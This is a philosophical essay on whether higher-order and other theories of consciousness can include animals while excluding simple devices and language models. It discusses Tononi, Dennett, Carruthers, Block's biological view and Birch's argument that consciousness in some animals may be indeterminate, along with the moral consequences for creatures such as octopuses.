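Integrated information theory is a precedent for accepting the liberal horn. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that the theory gives a high score for consciousness to a large grid of simple logic gates that does nothing interesting, and that a big enough grid would score higher than a human brain. He took this to refute the theory, but Giulio Tononi, the theory's founder, accepted that the grid would be conscious. Tononi suggested that even looking at a blank wall involves a rich experience of space, and that grid-like areas of the cortex may produce it.

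Tononi accepts a result that most people find absurd because he starts from features that he takes every experience to have, such as unity, and works out what a physical system needs in order to have them. Ludwig doubts that experience is always unified, partly because repeating random syllables aloud makes people worse at a visual search. He thinks two separate conscious processes are in conflict. But if Tononi's starting point is right, it follows that the grid is conscious.

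Higher-order theorists have no comparable argument about the light sensor. They support the transitivity principle with examples of people, such as the man who is in pain but wholly unaware of it. These examples suggest that a state is conscious only if its subject is aware of it, but not that a circuit registering another circuit's output has the right kind of awareness. A theorist could therefore accept all the examples and deny that the sensor is conscious. Theorists who accept that it is conscious have no independent support for this absurd consequence, but under Block's 1978 standard they can still try to explain the absurdity away, since our intuition about the sensor is poor evidence.

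Accepting this horn might have few moral consequences. In a 2022 paper on materialism and the moral status of animals, Birch discusses Andrew Lee's example of an animal whose only experience is of slight brightness. He thinks this experience plausibly does not justify giving the animal's interests extra priority, because it doesn't register whether things are going well or badly for the animal. The same would apply to the light sensor, if it has interests at all.

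A liberal view of machine consciousness need not include devices like light sensors. Pelczar's functionalism about inputs and outputs requires little of the internal workings of a robot that behaves like a person, but a light sensor has nothing like a brain's inputs and outputs. A higher-order theorist who counts the sensor as conscious therefore can't rely on Pelczar's argument.

### Denying consciousness to most animals

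Carruthers once accepted the chauvinist horn in his argument about chimpanzees. In 1995 Daniel Dennett gave a different reason for denying consciousness to other animals. He argued that consciousness requires a kind of organisation that lets a creature reflect on what it takes in and represent it again in new ways. He thought that only humans readily develop this organisation, and that even they lack it at birth.

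One of Dennett's examples is a snake hunting a mouse. The snake uses sight or heat to strike, smell to find the dead mouse, and touch to locate its head before swallowing. It never substitutes one sense for another, so it will search by smell for a mouse in plain view. Dennett doubted that there is a single subject here to which everything appears at once.

The example supports the claim that snakes lack unified experience like ours. It gives less support to the claim that they have no experience, since a snake could have separate experiences of heat, smell and touch. It also doesn't apply to dogs, which readily look for something they have smelled. Dennett's conclusion covers dogs only if reflection is necessary for any experience, not just for unified or human-like experience.

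Someone who accepts the chauvinist horn can try to make it less morally troubling by arguing that unconscious interests matter too. Carruthers imagined a person called Phenumb, who feels nothing when his desires are satisfied or frustrated. Most people would still think it wrong to ruin Phenumb's plans. Carruthers used this to argue that frustrated desires can deserve sympathy even if they don't feel like anything, so we might owe concern to animals that lack phenomenal consciousness.

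Phenumb differs from such an animal in an important way because, as Birch points out, a conscious being with no good or bad feelings can still consciously notice that its projects have failed. Birch also doubts that representing something as good or bad is enough to make a being's interests morally important. In an experiment by Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues, larger sums of money seemed to motivate people more strongly even when they did not consciously see the amounts. Some learning algorithms also assign values to outcomes, and few people think that this alone makes an algorithm's interests morally important.

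### Requiring biology

A third option is to require biology, which would include animals and exclude present machines. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* defines this requirement as the thesis that only something with biological states can have experiences. Saad argues that the thesis is especially important for deciding whether AI systems could be conscious, but does not defend it.

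Block explores this option in his 2025 paper "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", which distinguishes roles from realizers. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and a realizer is the mechanism that carries it out. Fragility, for example, is a role whose realizer is irregular molecular structure in glass and tiny cracks in cast iron. Functionalists identify consciousness with a role. Block suggests that it may depend on the realizer, such as the electrochemical signalling in nervous systems, where signals are mostly electrical within cells and chemical between them.

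Chandaria and colleagues note that on Block's view, emphasising roles favours AI consciousness, while emphasising realizers favours consciousness in simpler animals. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast in January 2026, Block said that we have to extrapolate from humans and don't know which kind of property to use. He said he would give each 50% if he had to assign probabilities.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a language model has a 60% chance of being conscious and a bee 10% if roles are what matter, but 0% and 80% if realizers are. If the two approaches get equal weight, the model has a 30% chance and the bee 45%. Neither approach alone gives figures close to these.

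Block admits that his positive evidence is slight. Comb jellies, which may have been the first animals, have an almost entirely electrical nervous system at one stage of life. Block suggested that such nervous systems were an evolutionary dead end, whereas electrochemical ones led to complex animals, including us. Biologists still dispute whether comb jellies came first. Even if they did, chemical signalling might have helped animals to learn without making them conscious.

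Block's case against assuming functionalism is stronger. A computer can run every computation involved in freezing without anything turning to ice, but a computer that runs the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. Block thinks we don't know whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning. If it is like freezing, a machine could meet any higher-order requirement, wherever the line is drawn, without having an experience.

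A higher-order theorist could add biology to her requirement. The table shows what this does to a low setting, which asks only that one state register another, and to a high setting, which asks for human-like thoughts about one's own mind:

| System | Low setting | Low setting plus biology | High setting plus biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sensor | Conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |
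| Language model | Conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Five living neurons wired like the five-unit device | Conscious | Conscious | Not conscious |
| Dog | Conscious | Conscious | Not conscious |
| Adult human | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |

If the theorist requires a conscious system to be biological, the high setting still excludes the dog. The low setting then excludes the machines but still includes the five living neurons, which use the same signalling as a brain. Herzog and colleagues described their small networks in terms of neurons, so their argument applies to living networks as well as artificial ones. The theorist could require a whole living animal, but then the worm *C. elegans* qualifies if any of its neurons monitors another. To exclude the neurons or the worm and keep the dog, she needs a setting between the two in the table, and the biological requirement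 does not determine where that setting should be.

Godfrey-Smith (2023) defends a version that relies less on a sharp rule. He thinks nervous systems are special and biological properties probably matter to consciousness, so the gap between distant animals and computers is wider than many people assume. A fly has the properties he considers important, and an artificial system would need different hardware to be as good a candidate. This gives a reason to rank the fly above the language model, but it doesn't settle how to rank the fly against a few neurons in a dish.

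### Is this chauvinism about materials?

Critics can accuse Block of the chauvinism he once found in physicalism. If consciousness requires the electrochemistry of Earth's animals, then Martians whose brains work differently are not conscious, even if they write novels. But Block is a chauvinist about machines only if some machine with the right functional role but the wrong physical makeup is conscious, which is what the two sides dispute.

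Block also said in the interview that he cares about mechanisms, not the material itself. Neurons use ions such as calcium and potassium, but a nervous system with different ions and similar mechanisms might do as well. He contrasted this with Seth's emphasis on the material. Because Seth allows for some "substrate flexibility," *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* places him between functionalism and biological naturalism.

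This reply makes the view less chauvinist but harder to distinguish from functionalism. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post responding to Block's paper, asks what the crucial mechanism is and reports that Lau had a similar reaction. One candidate is inhibition, in which one neuron makes another less likely to fire. Chemical signals allow this, but Block concedes that some electrical connections do too. The post also objects that any realizer has a lower-level causal role of its own. If the mechanism matters because of what it does, an engineer might build a substitute that does the same thing. Block would then be a functionalist about finer details, and he would face Shevlin's specificity problem of saying how fine those details must be.

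Block can answer that sufficiently fine levels no longer count as computational. That may be true, but we still wouldn't know which level consciousness depends on.

Higher-order theorists who doubt that machines will be conscious could also argue that only biological materials can carry out the functions that consciousness requires, a view Pelczar distinguishes from Block's. Michel and Lau's suspicion that their mechanism might need nearly biological hardware is of this kind. Such a view fits a functional theory better than Block's does, and an engineer could refute it by building the mechanism in silicon. But it excludes only machines that fail to perform the function, so it cannot exclude the light sensor from a theory on which the sensor already performs it.

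Whether rejecting functionalism is enough to rule out conscious machines is also disputed. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* discusses whether life is necessary for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues report Seth's point that a sceptic about silicon AI need not claim that it is, because it is very likely enough that running the right computations is not sufficient for consciousness. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* objects that several views reject computational functionalism and still allow conscious AI. Integrated information theory, for example, makes consciousness depend on a system's physical causal structure, not on the program it runs.

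### No fact about animals

In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), Carruthers concludes that there is no fact about whether animals are phenomenally conscious. Birch explains the argument with the example of a person who calls some places "that sort of neighbourhood." Suppose every neighbourhood she calls this is both well off and low in gun ownership. In another country, some neighbourhoods are well off but full of guns. To find out whether they are "that sort," we could show them to her and see what she says.

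The argument about consciousness is as follows:

1. We form the concept of phenomenal consciousness by attending to our own experiences and thinking of them as "that sort of thing."
2. In our own case, the concept fits several properties equally well, because they always occur together in us. A state may enter a system that shares information widely, for example, and also enter one with the detailed structure of the human version.
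3. To find out which property the concept picks out in an animal that has only one of them, someone would have to experience the animal's state from the inside and judge whether it was "that sort of thing."
4. Nobody can do this, and there is no fact about what anyone would judge if they could.
5. So there is no fact about whether the animal's state is phenomenally conscious.

The second step can be applied to higher-order theories using the invented scale from earlier, on which any setting above 0 and up to 9 fitted the evidence from humans. If nothing makes one of these settings correct, a system is definitely conscious only when it passes all of them and definitely unconscious only when it fails all of them. The human, with a score of 9, is then definitely conscious, and the "ouch" machine, with 0, is definitely unconscious. There is no fact about whether the dog or the light sensor is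 conscious, because the dog passes a setting of 5 but fails one of 6, and the light sensor passes a setting of 2 but fails one of 3.

A theorist who accepts this conclusion no longer has to choose between the horns, because there is no fact about whether animals or the light sensor are conscious for her theory to get wrong. But she has to give up the two verdicts that made the dilemma seem pressing, that animals are conscious and that the sensor is not. People who are certain that a dog with a broken leg is in pain will not accept that there is no fact about it, and she may find it nearly as hard to say the same about the sensor. She could exclude the sensor by arguing that no setting below 3 is a serious candidate, but that requires the kind of principled threshold she could not find before.

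The fourth step is the most doubtful. Many questions about what someone would judge have no answer, but it doesn't follow that the thing she would be judging is indeterminate. If pain is a real property, an animal could have it whether or not any human could take up the animal's point of view. Carruthers can reply that this objection assumes our concept already refers to one particular property, when the argument is about what could make it do so.

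Nicholas Shea proposes that the concept of consciousness refers to whatever property explains why the predictions we make with it succeed. For instance, we successfully predict that people will later remember what they consciously saw but not what they saw unconsciously. Similarly, if the person in the example correctly predicts that litter will soon disappear from "that sort of neighbourhood," and wealth explains this while gun ownership does not, she is probably talking about wealth.

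Birch thinks this may answer Carruthers. Some property probably includes just enough detail to explain the links between consciousness, memory and imagination. That would give higher-order theorists a principled level of detail, but the level would depend on which predictions count. A property that explains why people can report what they consciously see may include language, and then infants and dogs would lack it.

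### Two properties under one concept

Birch's own argument concerns a different pair of properties, which David Papineau had discussed in 2002. It applies to a posteriori materialism, the view that consciousness is a physical property but that we cannot learn this by analysing the concept of consciousness, just as nobody could discover that water is H₂O by analysing the concept of water. His reasoning has four steps:

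1. Beliefs often help to determine what a concept refers to, but materialists of this kind think that many of our beliefs about consciousness are false, such as the belief that no physical property could explain it. We can't defer to experts either, because their textbooks refer us back to our own experience.
2. The concept must therefore refer to whatever property our conscious states have and our unconscious states lack.
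3. At least two properties fit that description. One is functional, such as being the object of a suitable higher-order thought. The other is the neural mechanism that performs this function in humans.
4. Nothing makes either property the better candidate, so it is indeterminate which of them the concept refers to.

The two properties probably occur in different animals. Evidence from humans links conscious experience to the neocortex, a part of the brain found only in mammals. Birds, fish and octopuses may have evolved the same function with a different mechanism, and future AI systems might have it too. It would then be indeterminate whether any of them was conscious. This indeterminacy would be more widespread than that caused by the vague boundaries discussed earlier, which might affect only a few species.

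Shea's proposal is less helpful here. We can explain why people remember conscious experiences by describing the function or the neurons that carry it out, and the two explanations support each other. Predictions about insects or robots could distinguish the two, but we can't tell whether those predictions succeed without first deciding what the concept refers to.

The two horns now involve different kinds of creature. A dog shares much of our neural mechanism, so it may be definitely conscious. A bird may have the function without the mechanism. If so, there is no fact about whether it is conscious. But Birch assumes, for the sake of argument, that scientists will agree on the function. If the function is higher-order representation, someone still has to say how much is enough, and a light sensor that had enough would be an indeterminate case like the bird.

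In his 2002 paper on Commander Data, Block starts from a similar pair of properties, but he assumes that there is a fact about which one is consciousness and argues that we have no way to find out. Someone who agrees with him can keep the 50% probabilities as uncertainty about a real answer, but if Birch is right, there is no such answer.

Higher-order theorists can avoid Birch's argument by saying that the transitivity principle is part of what we mean by "conscious." The concept would then refer to a functional property, and birds that had it would be conscious. The theorists would have to reject the argument's first step and hold that analysing the concept reveals what consciousness is, which many philosophers who share Block's doubts about functionalism deny. They would also still have to decide which kind of awareness counts, because the principle requires only that it be "appropriate."

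### The moral cost

Birch thinks an animal's interests deserve higher priority if it consciously experiences their satisfaction or frustration than if it behaves similarly but experiences nothing. He finds this plausible on almost any ethical theory. If there is no fact about whether birds or octopuses have such experiences, there is no fact about whether their interests deserve that priority.

The octopus is a good example because the other evidence is strong. In a 2021 study, Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid, and they groomed the injured spot until she gave them a local anaesthetic. They later avoided the chamber where she had injected them and preferred the one where they had felt the anaesthetic. An animal welfare scientist would usually treat this as evidence of pain. On Birch's argument, no further experiment could establish whether the pain was conscious, because there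 would be nothing left to discover.

We would still have to decide how to treat octopuses. Birch considers four rules and finds something wrong with each:

| Rule for animals whose consciousness is indeterminate | Birch's objection |
|---|---|
| Treat them as conscious or as unconscious, as long as you stay consistent | An arbitrary choice about a bird would bind you in every later decision about fish, insects and robots |
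| Treat them exactly as if they were conscious whenever they might suffer | It ignores the difference between a definite obligation and an indefinite one |
| Treat them as conscious, but always put definitely conscious animals first | It favours animals merely because they share our neural mechanism |
| Treat them as conscious, but give definitely conscious animals extra weight | It has the same bias, and any particular weight would be arbitrary |

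To show why the bias matters, Birch imagines a species of bird that evolves the ability to reflect on its experiences and on ethics. The birds' concept of consciousness, formed from their own case, is indeterminate between the function they share with us and their own neural mechanism. By the third rule, they could put any bird ahead of any human, using the same reasoning we would use to put mammals ahead of them.

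Changing a theory's setting cannot remove this form of chauvinism, because both species have the function and differ only in what carries it out. Birch thinks the result may be a reason to hope that some other view is correct, but he does not treat it as evidence against materialism, since a view can be true and have bleak consequences. He leaves open whether any other view would do better.
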